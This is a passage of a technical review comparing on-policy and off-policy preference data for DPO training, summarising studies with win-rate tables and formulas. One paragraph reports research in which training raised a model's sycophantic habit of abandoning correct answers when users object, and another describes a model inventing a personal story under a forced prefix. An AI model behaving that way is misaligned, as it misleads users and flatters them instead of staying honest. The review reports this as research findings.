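Training a policy on other models' responses has sometimes worked as well as training it on its own. Li and Khashabi compared the two sources on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama model that has had only supervised fine-tuning. They used the same prompts, DPO loss, reward model for labelling and number of pairs for both sources. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. HelpSteer2 is another public preference dataset.

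| Model and dataset | Before training | Off-policy | On-policy | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |
| Tulu, UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tulu, HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |

The two sources were always within a point of each other, and the mix beat both every time. The mix also had the highest average on eight benchmarks that don't use a judge model.

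The results differed between tasks. For Llama trained on UltraFeedback prompts, on-policy data gave scores 5.72 points higher on mathematics and 7.02 higher on coding, but 2.85 lower on creative writing and 3.29 lower on personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi conclude that on-policy data suits tasks with a correct answer, and off-policy data those on which people's tastes differ. But AlpacaEval has only 805 instructions, so each category is small. On 100 instructions, a plain win rate of 28% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the two lower scores could easily be due to chance.

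The on-policy pairs may also have had a clearer contrast, because only they consisted of the best and worst of several responses. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled for contrast in *AIR*. For each prompt, they collected four responses from Tulu-3-8B-SFT and four from other open models, and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score them from 0 to 9. They then built datasets of 30,000 pairs with the same distribution of score differences.

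Training on purely off-policy data gave an average over six benchmarks that was 1.18 points higher than training on purely on-policy data. The best dataset paired one of the policy's responses with responses from other models, and its average was another 1.38 points higher. He and colleagues matched the differences between the responses' scores but don't report matching the scores themselves, so the other models may simply have written better responses.

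### Better answers

A stronger model can supply answers that the policy would rarely write. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested how much answer quality affects training. They gathered five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations. Before this training, the model's length-controlled win rate was 12.7%.

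| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response changed the result by at most 2.9. In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and widened the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Using better chosen responses with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

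On-policy data also helped, but less than better chosen responses did. Making 10% of the training set on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, and from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. A 20% share did no better. These experiments don't fully separate quality from distance, because the mix of models that wrote the responses may also have differed across the five quality levels.

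Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, that policy is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The ideal policy depends on the data only through the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions, so two datasets with the same ratio have the same ideal policy, even if one is much further from the reference policy. If $\beta=1$ and the reference policy writes the rejected responses, the ideal policy is $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen responses. This assumes perfect optimisation and data that cover every response the policy might write, so distance can still matter in practice.

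A better source helps only if the dataset contains better answers. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, varied the source of the pairs and the starting point. They used either the stored pairs, the best and worst of six responses from the model before preference training, or two of those six picked at random. They tried each source with and without first fine-tuning the model on the dataset's chosen responses, which gave six settings. They call the model's own samples "off-policy" because they use the stricter definition of on-policy.

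The table gives the results for DPO. Each figure is 100 times the average score that ArmoRM, a reward model, gave the trained model's responses to validation prompts. Matrenok and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ in each setting and kept the best. The Llama model is Tulu-3-8B-SFT and the other is Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Training pairs | Llama, Magpie-Air | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
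|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 18.71 | 17.64 | 14.45 | 13.68 |
| Own, best and worst | 17.34 | 18.03 | 14.80 | 14.75 |
| Own, random two | 17.74 | 17.91 | 14.70 | 14.41 |
| Fine-tuned first, stored | 19.12 | 18.72 | 14.39 | 14.02 |
| Fine-tuned first, own best and worst | 18.74 | 18.69 | 14.42 | 14.69 |
| Fine-tuned first, own random two | 18.72 | 18.59 | 14.30 | 14.41 |

On Magpie-Air, both models scored highest when they were fine-tuned and then trained with DPO on the dataset's stored pairs, although the margin was tiny for Mistral. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is stronger than either starting model, wrote the responses in those pairs. On UltraFeedback, both models scored highest when they were trained with DPO on their own samples, without fine-tuning first. Matrenok and colleagues consider UltraFeedback's responses worse than the starting models' own, and fine-tuning on the chosen ones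 lowered both models' scores even before DPO.

Distance may explain why, without fine-tuning, Mistral learned more from its own responses than from Magpie-Air's better ones, while Tulu did not. Tulu is itself a Llama model, so the Magpie-Air responses were probably closer to what it would write.

### Clearer contrasts

Preference training can work even when the chosen responses are no better than the policy's own. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two weak responses. The first test used a trivial goal, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 per response on average. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. When it was instead trained with DPO to prefer three headings over two, it learned to favor more headings and went far beyond either example.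 The average rose to 81.1, and the model made almost every word a heading.

They then trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT on pairs in which a small model wrote the chosen response and an even smaller one wrote the rejected response. For comparison, the Tülu 3 dataset includes some of the policy's own responses and many from much larger models, and uses GPT-4o as the judge.

| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
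|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3 dataset | 63.0 | 32.8 |

Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the starting model, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B averages only 45.8. Pairs with no on-policy responses and no strong teacher therefore worked as well as a dataset that had both.

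Geng and colleagues repeated the experiment with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Performance rose with the difference in quality between the paired responses, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also stopped helping much once they were as good as the policy's own.

Training the policy with DPO to prefer the 72B model's responses over those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. Pairing the same 72B responses with those of smaller models helped. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected 32B and 14B responses were so much better than the policy's own that DPO was training it to avoid good behaviour.

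This seems to contradict the finding that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Part of the disagreement comes from using different benchmarks. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, improving the chosen responses from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval but only 3.4 on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 1.1 on GSM8K. Geng and colleagues average eleven benchmarks, of which AlpacaEval is one.

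The Olmo 3 developers used the same approach. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that their first attempt, which used better models to generate the responses, did not improve on the Olmo 2 preference data. Pairs ranked by a GPT judge did much better once the developers made sure the two responses differed clearly in quality. Adding pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B improved overall performance further, because the two kinds of data helped on different tasks.

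### More varied answers

Li and Khashabi suggest that off-policy data help by adding variety, since UltraFeedback's responses come from many models and a single policy's responses tend to be repetitive. They tested this by trying to get more varied responses from Llama alone. On-policy DPO reached a win rate of 26.9% with sampling at temperature 1, 26.2% at temperature 3, and 21.4% when the model was asked for a different answer each time. The mix of on-policy and off-policy data reached 29.4%, but its responses also had a much higher average reward (−3.4, against −9.4 at temperature 1), so its higher win rate may be due to quality as much as variety.

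They also trained on subsets of UltraFeedback. Choosing the pairs with the highest total reward worked better than choosing the pairs most probable under the policy, except when they kept half the data.

Variety in who writes the responses can matter for a different reason. In delta learning, one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, so the policy could learn to tell the writers apart instead of learning what makes an answer good. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature, such as the use of bullet points, predicts which response is the chosen one:

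$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of the two models' responses that have the feature. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. Classifier accuracy and total variation distance are related in the same way, but here the chosen and rejected responses are compared with each other instead of with the policy. When many models supply both the chosen and the rejected responses, such features are less likely to predict which response was chosen.

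In one study, training a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on responses from many models raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. When pairs of models rewrote the responses to the same prompts, the score fell by 0.14 points on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also improved when trained on the original data, but training on response pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B made half of them worse. For these six, models other than the one being trained probably wrote nearly all the responses in both datasets, so the off-policy gap is unlikely to explain the difference. Using more models to write the responses, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the six.

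However, delta learning doesn't always fail on Olmo models. Geng and colleagues used pairs from two small Qwen models to raise a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model's score from 50.0 to 55.0. Training on the Olmo 2 preference data instead gave 54.8. The two studies used different model sizes, benchmarks and pairs, so it is unclear why their results disagree.

The same problem can arise when the policy writes one side. He and colleagues compared three datasets in which half the responses came from the policy and half from other models:

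| Who wrote which response | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Policy and other models on both sides | 29.39 |
| Policy always chosen, other models always rejected | 23.37 |
| Other models always chosen, policy always rejected | 15.88 |

The starting model averaged 16.87 on these benchmarks, so training on the last dataset made it worse. A two-sample test on the pooled responses would show little difference between the three datasets.

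He et al. attribute the collapse partly to DPO suppressing the model's own responses. But Pan et al. trained the same starting model with other models' best responses as chosen and its own as rejected, and its win rate rose from 12.7% to 37.6%. The results may differ because Pan et al. generated new rejected responses as the policy changed, whereas He et al. used low-scoring ones from the starting checkpoint. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone reached a win rate of 35.8%. This fits another result from Pan et al., that DPO behaves much like supervised fine-tuning when the rejected responses are fresh and $\beta$ is small.

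A dataset can also improve benchmark scores while teaching the model an unwanted habit. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Training only on the pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B raised it to 35%, and reversing the labels on those pairs lowered it to 0.6%. The larger Qwen model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and the policy apparently learned this difference from a dataset with no obvious examples of it.

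### Labels and the judge's taste

These results may depend as much on the labels and the judge as on the source of the responses. He et al. kept the responses the same and changed only how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged them. Scoring each response separately gave an average 3.12 points higher than comparing responses in pairs with detailed guidelines, a larger difference than any they report between on-policy and off-policy mixtures.

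Differences in labelling also complicate the UltraFeedback results from Matrenok and colleagues. GPT-4 labelled the stored pairs, while ArmoRM labelled the models' own responses and also scored the trained models. This gave the on-policy data an advantage, because its labels came from the same model that scored the results. The comparison on Magpie-Air, where the stored pairs did best, is fairer because ArmoRM labelled both kinds of data.

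Li and Khashabi used the same reward model to label both sources, but AlpacaEval's usual judge could still have favoured the style of GPT-4's responses in UltraFeedback. This would probably matter most in creative writing, which has no correct answer to check and is one of the two tasks on which off-policy data did better.

Response length may also have influenced the results. In at least a fifth of Olmo 3's pairs from the two Qwen models, the chosen response was 564 or more tokens longer than the rejected one. A policy trained on such pairs could learn to write longer responses, which many judges reward.

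The AlpacaEval judge's preferences can't explain all the gains from delta learning, though. In the study by Geng and colleagues, the average score on the other ten benchmarks rose from 61.7 to 66.1 with either the best small-model pairs or the Tülu 3 dataset. Both datasets also raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 31.2 to 42.6. Better labels don't seem to explain the gains either. When GPT-4o relabelled the best small-model pairs, its labels matched the simple rule of preferring the larger model's response 80.5% of the time, and training on them gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the rule.

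## Does a measured gap predict the size of the gain?

No published study appears to have compared a classifier test or MMD on preference data with the gain from training. The nearest evidence comes from studies that instead used the policy's own probabilities, the distance between chosen and rejected responses, or the quality of the responses. *P²-DPO* takes a strongly negative average on its preference-strength score as a sign that DPO will learn slowly, but it scores only three sets of pairs, which is too few to test that prediction.

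### Four datasets for one policy

Wang and colleagues report consistency weight, reward and win rate for the same datasets. They trained Gemma-2-9B with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, they collected five responses and paired the ones ArmoRM scored best and worst. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the off-policy responses. Gemma-2 produced the "rewritten" data by rewriting Qwen's answers, and the "continued" data by continuing from the first four tokens of each answer.

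| Data | Consistency weight | Average reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | 0.54 | 0.151 | 65.8% |
| Rewritten | 0.68 | 0.151 | 68.4% |
| Continued | 0.90 | 0.150 | 71.9% |
| On-policy | 0.91 | 0.147 | 68.4% |

Before training, the model scored 47.9%. Across the four datasets, the rank correlation between weight and win rate is 0.63, where 1 would mean that both put the datasets in the same order. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this high would still occur a quarter of the time. For reward, the rank correlation is −0.5.

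Neither the weight nor the reward is enough to predict the gain alone. The continued and on-policy data have almost the same weight, but their win rates differ by 3.5 points. The off-policy and rewritten data have the same reward, but their win rates differ by 2.6 points. The rewritten data lead to the same win rate as the on-policy data despite being much further from the policy, presumably because their responses are better.

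A formula that adds 2.0 points for each 0.1 of weight and 1.2 points for each 0.001 of reward matches all four win rates to within 0.2 points. But a formula with three adjustable numbers (these two and a starting level) will almost always fit four results closely, so it needs to be tested on a different policy.

Wang and colleagues report the same figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct: a weight of 0.60 and a reward of 0.151 for off-policy data, 0.89 and 0.146 for continued data, and 1.01 and 0.144 for on-policy data. From these, the formula predicts that the three datasets would perform within about 0.1 points of each other. The actual win rates were 46.9%, 50.6% and 48.1%, respectively.

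Tuning may also explain part of the continued data's lead. Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and prefix length for those data, but used the SimPO team's recommended settings for on-policy data.

### Longer prefixes and higher temperatures

Lengthening the prefix moves the data away from the policy in small steps. As Gemma-2 received more of Qwen's answer, the consistency weight fell steadily. The reward rose quickly over the first ten tokens, then slowly, and began to fall after about 50. The win rate was highest with prefixes of two to ten tokens and declined with longer ones. The gain therefore rose and then fell as the gap widened, a pattern that no "closer is better" rule can predict.

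One of their examples shows how a few tokens can matter so much. When asked to describe a time it had helped someone, Gemma-2 answered that it had no personal experiences, and ArmoRM gave this a reward of 0.08. When the answer had to begin with "A few years ago", Gemma-2 made up a story about tutoring a girl in mathematics and received 0.23. The prefix changed what the response was about but barely changed how typical of Gemma-2 the wording was.

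They also varied the temperature at which Gemma-2 continued the prefix:

| Temperature | Consistency weight | Reward difference within pairs | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.0153 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.0157 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.0162 | 70.6% |

The average reward hardly changed. Wang and colleagues attribute the peak to a trade-off, since a higher temperature gives more contrast within each pair but less consistency with the policy. But the differences are small, and a plain win rate of 71% on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the peak could be due to chance.

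The choice of outside model made a much larger difference. Gemma-2 reached 65.8% with responses from Qwen2.5-72B and 65.9% with those from Llama-3.3-70B, but only 57.2% with those from Athene-70B. A classifier would probably distinguish all three models' responses from Gemma-2's almost perfectly, so its accuracy could hardly have predicted a difference of nearly nine points.

Wang and colleagues also got a different result with Mistral-Base, a Mistral 7B model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Training it on off-policy responses from Qwen worked clearly better than training it on its own. They attribute this to the much higher reward of Qwen's responses, and suggest that the gap does less harm to a model with little training after pretraining. They don't report a consistency weight for this model, so it isn't clear whether the gap was smaller or mattered less.

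### When the better source changes during training

Sun and colleagues ran two rounds of DPO, training the policy in each round either on UltraFeedback's stored pairs or on pairs of fresh responses from the current policy. PairRM labelled both kinds. They used three models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had preference training, while Zephyr (based on Mistral 7B) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) had only had supervised fine-tuning.

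The table gives the change in length-controlled win rate from each starting point. The fourth column shows how often the policy gave its own response a higher probability than a stored one.

| Starting point | Stored pairs | Own pairs | Own response more probable | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | +3.1 | +9.5 | 91.1% | 0.62 |
| Llama-3 after stored pairs | +0.1 | +12.8 | 94.0% | 0.66 |
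| Llama-3 after own pairs | +2.3 | +10.5 | 91.1% | 0.69 |
| Zephyr | +12.7 | +5.6 | 88.8% | 0.40 |
| Zephyr after stored pairs | +3.0 | +12.5 | 89.6% | 0.66 |
| Zephyr after own pairs | +8.5 | +5.5 | 96.5% | 0.58 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 87.0% | 0.23 |
| Phi-2 after stored pairs | +0.5 | −1.1 | 84.3% | 0.25 |
| Phi-2 after own pairs | +1.5 | +1.3 | 85.9% | 0.23 |

In the first round, on-policy data gave Llama-3 three times the gain of off-policy data, but gave Zephyr only 0.4 times the gain. After one round of training on off-policy data, Zephyr also gained more from on-policy data. Sun and colleagues conclude that a policy first needs varied data to learn which responses the judge prefers, and later needs good responses to refine what it has learned.

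The second round on stored pairs seems to reuse the pairs from the first. Repeated pairs would probably add less, which could explain part of the change in Zephyr. Reuse can't explain Llama-3's first round, or why Zephyr gained more than twice as much from its own responses after training on stored pairs as before.

The share in the fourth column is a rough sign of the gap, but it was nearly the same at a Zephyr starting point where stored pairs worked better (88.8%) and at one where Zephyr's own pairs did (89.6%). With 2,000 prompts, that difference is about the size of the sampling error. The share was highest, at 96.5%, at another starting point where stored pairs worked better. A cutoff at 89% would pick the better source for eight of the nine starting points, but only someone who had seen the results would choose it.

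### The boundary score

The last column shows the measure that Sun and colleagues propose for choosing between the two sources. For each prompt, they take two stored responses and two from the policy, and use PairRM to pick the better response in each of the four stored-policy pairs. The boundary score is the share of these comparisons that the policy's responses win. (The paper also prints the formula the other way round, but its algorithm and results fit this version.) The rule is to use the policy's responses if the score is above 0.5 and the stored ones if it is below. With 2,000 prompts, the check takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO through the full dataset.

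The derivation begins with an ideal distribution $\pi_G$ that agrees with the judge:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

If the judge prefers one response to another 75% of the time, $\pi_G$ gives the preferred response three times the probability of the other. Nobody can compute the distance from $\pi_G$ to the policy or to the source of the stored data, so Sun and colleagues ask which of these two ranks pairs of responses more like the judge does. They assume that the policy and the data source each always give their own responses a higher probability than the other's. The policy then agrees with the judge exactly when the judge prefers the policy's response, so they can compare the two by counting how often the judge prefers each one's responses.

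The paper supports this assumption with the shares of 84% to 97% in the table. The derivation assumes a large gap and then drops it from the calculation, leaving only a comparison of quality as measured by PairRM.

Sun and colleagues added two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, for a total of 15 starting points. The boundary score correctly predicted the better source for 14 of them. Always choosing the stored pairs would have been right for 11, because they worked better for every starting point of the three weakest models.

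But many of those differences are tiny. After the first round, Pythia scored 1.3% with stored pairs and 1.0% with its own. Only six differences exceed three points, all for Llama-3 and Zephyr. The score was right for five of those six. Always choosing stored pairs would have been right for two, and always choosing the policy's own pairs would have been right for four.

The method failed only once, for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs. PairRM preferred Zephyr's responses 58% of the time, but training on the stored pairs gained three points more. When GPT-4 compared the two sets with a correction for length, Zephyr's responses won only 46% of the time, so a better judge might have led to the right choice.

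With SLiC-HF, a different preference loss, the boundary score was right for eight of nine starting points. The exception was Llama-3 after it had already trained on stored pairs. Its score of 0.66 favoured training on its own responses, but doing so cut its win rate to 12.7%, while another round on stored pairs would have left it at 28.2%. How much a wrong choice hurts performance therefore matters to a developer, as well as how often a measure is right.

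Response quality can also fail to predict the gain. Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on pairs of responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again labelled by PairRM. GPT-4 rated these responses above UltraFeedback's chosen ones 59% of the time, but in the first round of training the Llama pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on the Llama pairs added 8.6 points, while a second round on UltraFeedback added 3.0.

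Sun and colleagues attribute the first-round result to UltraFeedback's greater diversity, which they measure as the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair. A simpler explanation is that UltraFeedback's paired responses differ more in quality. Two samples from one model are often about equally good, while UltraFeedback pairs the best of four responses, usually from different models, with one of the other three. Under either explanation, selecting by the boundary score would have led to the wrong dataset, because the score compares the average quality of two sets and doesn't measure differences within pairs.

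### Correlations over many training runs

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, come closest to testing whether a measure of the data predicts the gain. They trained three small policies on many versions of UltraFeedback and correlated properties of each dataset with the change in AlpacaEval win rate. In one group of datasets, a single model, either the policy or an outside model, wrote five responses to each prompt and ArmoRM picked the best and worst, so the prompts, selection rule and judge were the same whichever model wrote the responses.

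The table gives the win rates, as judged by GPT-4o mini. The number in brackets is the average difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses under the starting policy, ignoring its sign.

| Who wrote the pairs | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Gemma-2B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before training) | 12.6% | 14.2% | 16.1% |
| The policy | 22.4% (32) | 22.8% (120) | 27.0% (56) |
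| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.6% (74) | 27.8% (61) | 25.5% (110) |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 15.9% (92) | 24.6% (85) | 25.1% (103) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15.5% (159) | 19.4% (176) | 23.0% (245) |

On-policy data worked best for two of the three policies. The third, Llama-3.2, did better with responses from two larger models than with its own, even though its own have no gap. The three outside models ranked in the same order by gain for every policy. Gemma-2B gained slightly more from Llama-3-8B's responses than from those of its larger relative, Gemma-2-9B. If closeness determined the gain, the ranking should depend more on the policy.

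The numbers in brackets predict the order of the gains much better. For both Llama policies, they put all four datasets in the right order, including the two that beat Llama-3.2's own responses. For Gemma-2B, they swap only two datasets, whose win rates differ by 0.4 points. This pattern was found after the fact in 12 runs, and the difference also grows with response length. But it suggests that a measurement made with the policy before training can help predict the gain, even if it doesn't measure the off-policy gap.

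Huang and Goyal combine this difference, $p_\Delta$, with two others. One is the edit distance $e_\Delta$ between the chosen and rejected responses, counted in tokens, and the other is the difference in their rewards, $r_\Delta$:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

The value is high when the chosen response is clearly better but otherwise similar to the rejected one. They calculated the correlations over 13 ways of building a dataset:

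| Measure | Correlation with the change in AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|
| DCRM | 0.59 |
| Difference in log-probability | −0.55 |
| Edit distance | −0.51 |
| Difference in reward | 0.43 |

The combined measure's small lead means little because there were so few kinds of dataset. Its correlation with the results also differed between benchmarks. It was 0.49 for Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, and 0.20 for MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations.

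A stronger test is to use the measure to choose data. Huang and Goyal took five responses per prompt from each of two outside models and formed pairs with one response from each. Choosing the pair with the largest difference in reward gave win rates of 16.2%, 21.7% and 24.4% for the three policies, while choosing the pair with the highest DCRM gave 16.8%, 24.5% and 26.1%. Taking the distances into account therefore improved on using reward difference alone, though by only 0.6 points for Llama-2.

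Distance predicted the gain poorly when response quality was ignored. When Huang and Goyal chose the most similar pairs among Llama-2's own responses, regardless of reward, the win rate was 14.8%, compared with 22.4% when they paired the best and worst responses. The most similar pairs give the policy little to learn from.

In another experiment, changing only the labels changed the result, although the responses, and therefore the gap, stayed the same. Gemma-2B trained on pairs with one response from Llama-3-8B and one from Mistral. It reached 22.4% when ArmoRM chose the better response and 16.8% when Llama-3-8B's response was always labeled as better.

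The quality difference within preference pairs can by itself predict much of the gain, as Geng and colleagues showed with 21 pairings. The Tülu 3 dataset, built from different models and with a different method, followed the same relationship. The policy wrote none of the responses in the 21 datasets, so all of them were off-policy, yet their results differed widely. A measure of the gap between the data and the policy would have to improve on the prediction from quality to be worth computing.

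### Evidence from other kinds of fine-tuning

Researchers have studied the same question more thoroughly for supervised fine-tuning, in which a "student" model imitates a "teacher" model's answers. The methods carry over to DPO, but the results may not, because imitation has no rejected responses.

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) correlated several measures of the training data with the reasoning ability of five students after fine-tuning. The table gives the absolute values of the rank correlations. The paper calculates average rank separately for each student, while the other measures are the same for all five.

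| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's performance | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Quality according to a language model | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Length | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Average rank | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The student-specific measure was a better predictor than judged quality for three of the five students, equally good for one and worse for one. Length alone predicted as well as judged quality. Any study of the off-policy gap should therefore include length among its simple predictors, especially because longer responses are easier for a classifier to tell apart.

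*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested five base models with 20 teachers and found that larger and stronger teachers weren't always better. A score that adjusts the reward of the teacher's answers for their compatibility with the base model predicted the results better than almost all the alternatives. As with Gemma-2, quality and fit together were more informative than either alone.

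Two other studies found that distance predicts the size of the gain poorly. One of them, *In Good GRACEs* (2025), measured the KL divergence between teacher and student in both directions, along with several kinds of loss. None of these correlated with the student's performance across teachers. One reason the paper gives is that teachers reason in different styles, so losses on different teachers' answers aren't comparable. The measurements were taken after training, so they don't rule out that distance before training predicts the gain.

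*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models forget more when fine-tuning moves them further, as measured by KL divergence. A larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but the relationship was often reversed on another. Each correlation used only six runs, so even a correlation of 0.8 would fall just short of significance at the 5% level. The four datasets for Gemma-2 provide even less evidence.

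### Testing for harm instead of difference

Some statisticians test whether a difference between two distributions makes a model worse, not just whether the two differ. *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that compares a model's error rate on new labelled data with its original error rate. The test raises an alarm only if the error has increased by more than a chosen tolerance, and it keeps false alarms rare even if someone checks after every new example.

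*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) tests for harmful shift without labels for the new data. It trains additional classifiers to agree with the original model on its training data and disagree with it on the new data. If these classifiers disagree with the original model more often on the new data than they could on fresh data from the original source, the training data doesn't determine the right answers on the new data, so the original model's predictions there are unreliable.

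Like the domain adaptation bounds, total variation distance gives only an upper limit on this kind of harm. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes this point about evaluating a model on fixed responses instead of its own.

In RLHF, a developer could directly test whether the gap harms the reward model. They would train the model on the stored pairs, have the original judge label some pairs of the policy's responses, and compare the model's error rates on held-out stored pairs and on the policy pairs. If the model is wrong on 25% of 1,000 held-out stored pairs and 30% of 1,000 policy pairs, the difference is 2.5 standard errors.

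Two responses from the same policy are often close in quality, which makes them harder to rank even without a gap. The developer should therefore compare pairs on which the judge's preference is equally clear.

The test is less suitable for DPO, which has no separate reward model. The developer could test how well the trained policy ranks pairs, but Tang and colleagues found that ranking accuracy is a poor indicator of response quality. In RLHF, the policy changes during training, so the developer would have to keep repeating the test, which the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas allows.

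### What a decisive study would need

A decisive study would train many policies, each separately on data from every one of many sources. Some of the policies should have had only supervised fine-tuning and others full preference training, since Zephyr and Llama-3 gave opposite results. The sources should range from the policy's own checkpoints and close relatives to unrelated models, because classifier accuracy can't rank sources that are all far from the policy. Prefixes of different lengths could provide intermediate distances. Ten policies and 12 sources would require 120 training runs, which is feasible since Geng and colleagues trained one policy on 21 datasets.

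Training every policy on every source separates the effect of the gap from the effect of source quality. A good source should help all policies, while the gap depends on the combination of source and policy. Researchers can subtract the policy's average and the source's average from each result, then check whether the gap explains what is left.

Huang and Goyal's table allows a small version of this calculation. With the three outside sources, both models did better than the averages predict when trained on responses from a model in their own family. Llama-3.2 did 1.4 points better with Llama-3-8B's responses, and Gemma-2B did 0.6 points better with Gemma-2-9B's. But a plain win rate of 25% on 805 instructions has a standard error of 1.5 points, so these differences could easily be chance.

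To isolate the effect of the gap, the study would also have to hold quality fixed. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) did this for mathematics by keeping only the questions that all nine of its teachers answered correctly, with each teacher supplying its own answers. For preference data, researchers could keep only the prompts for which every source has a chosen and a rejected response with the required scores. Matching both the scores and the difference between them would avoid the weakness in the comparison by He and colleagues. One judge should label all the pairs, and a different one should evaluate the trained models.

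Matching answers on quality probably favors easy prompts, because those are the ones a weak and a strong model are likely to answer equally well. A second set of runs with unmatched data would show whether the gap is useful in practice, when quality varies too.

Researchers should measure the gap before training, separately for chosen and rejected responses, with the classifier, kernel and prompts fixed in advance. They should also run the same search over learning rates and $\beta$ for every dataset, and repeat training with several random seeds, so that differences due to tuning or chance aren't mistaken for an effect of the data.

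The last step is to test whether the gap helps predict the gain. A baseline model would use only the quality of the chosen responses, the difference in quality within pairs, and length. A second model would add the gap. Both would have to predict results for policies and sources left out of the fitting, since the formula for Gemma-2 failed when the policy changed. If the gap has a correlation of 0.3 with what the baseline leaves unexplained, an 80% chance of detecting it would need about 85 independent runs, and more if runs share policies and sources.

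The researchers should report how often each model picks the better of two datasets and how many points are lost when it picks the worse one. They should also compare the models with the boundary score, which needs only a judge and samples from the policy. So far, it has the best record of any measure for choosing between stored and on-policy data.

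## Can the gap warn of misleading gains?

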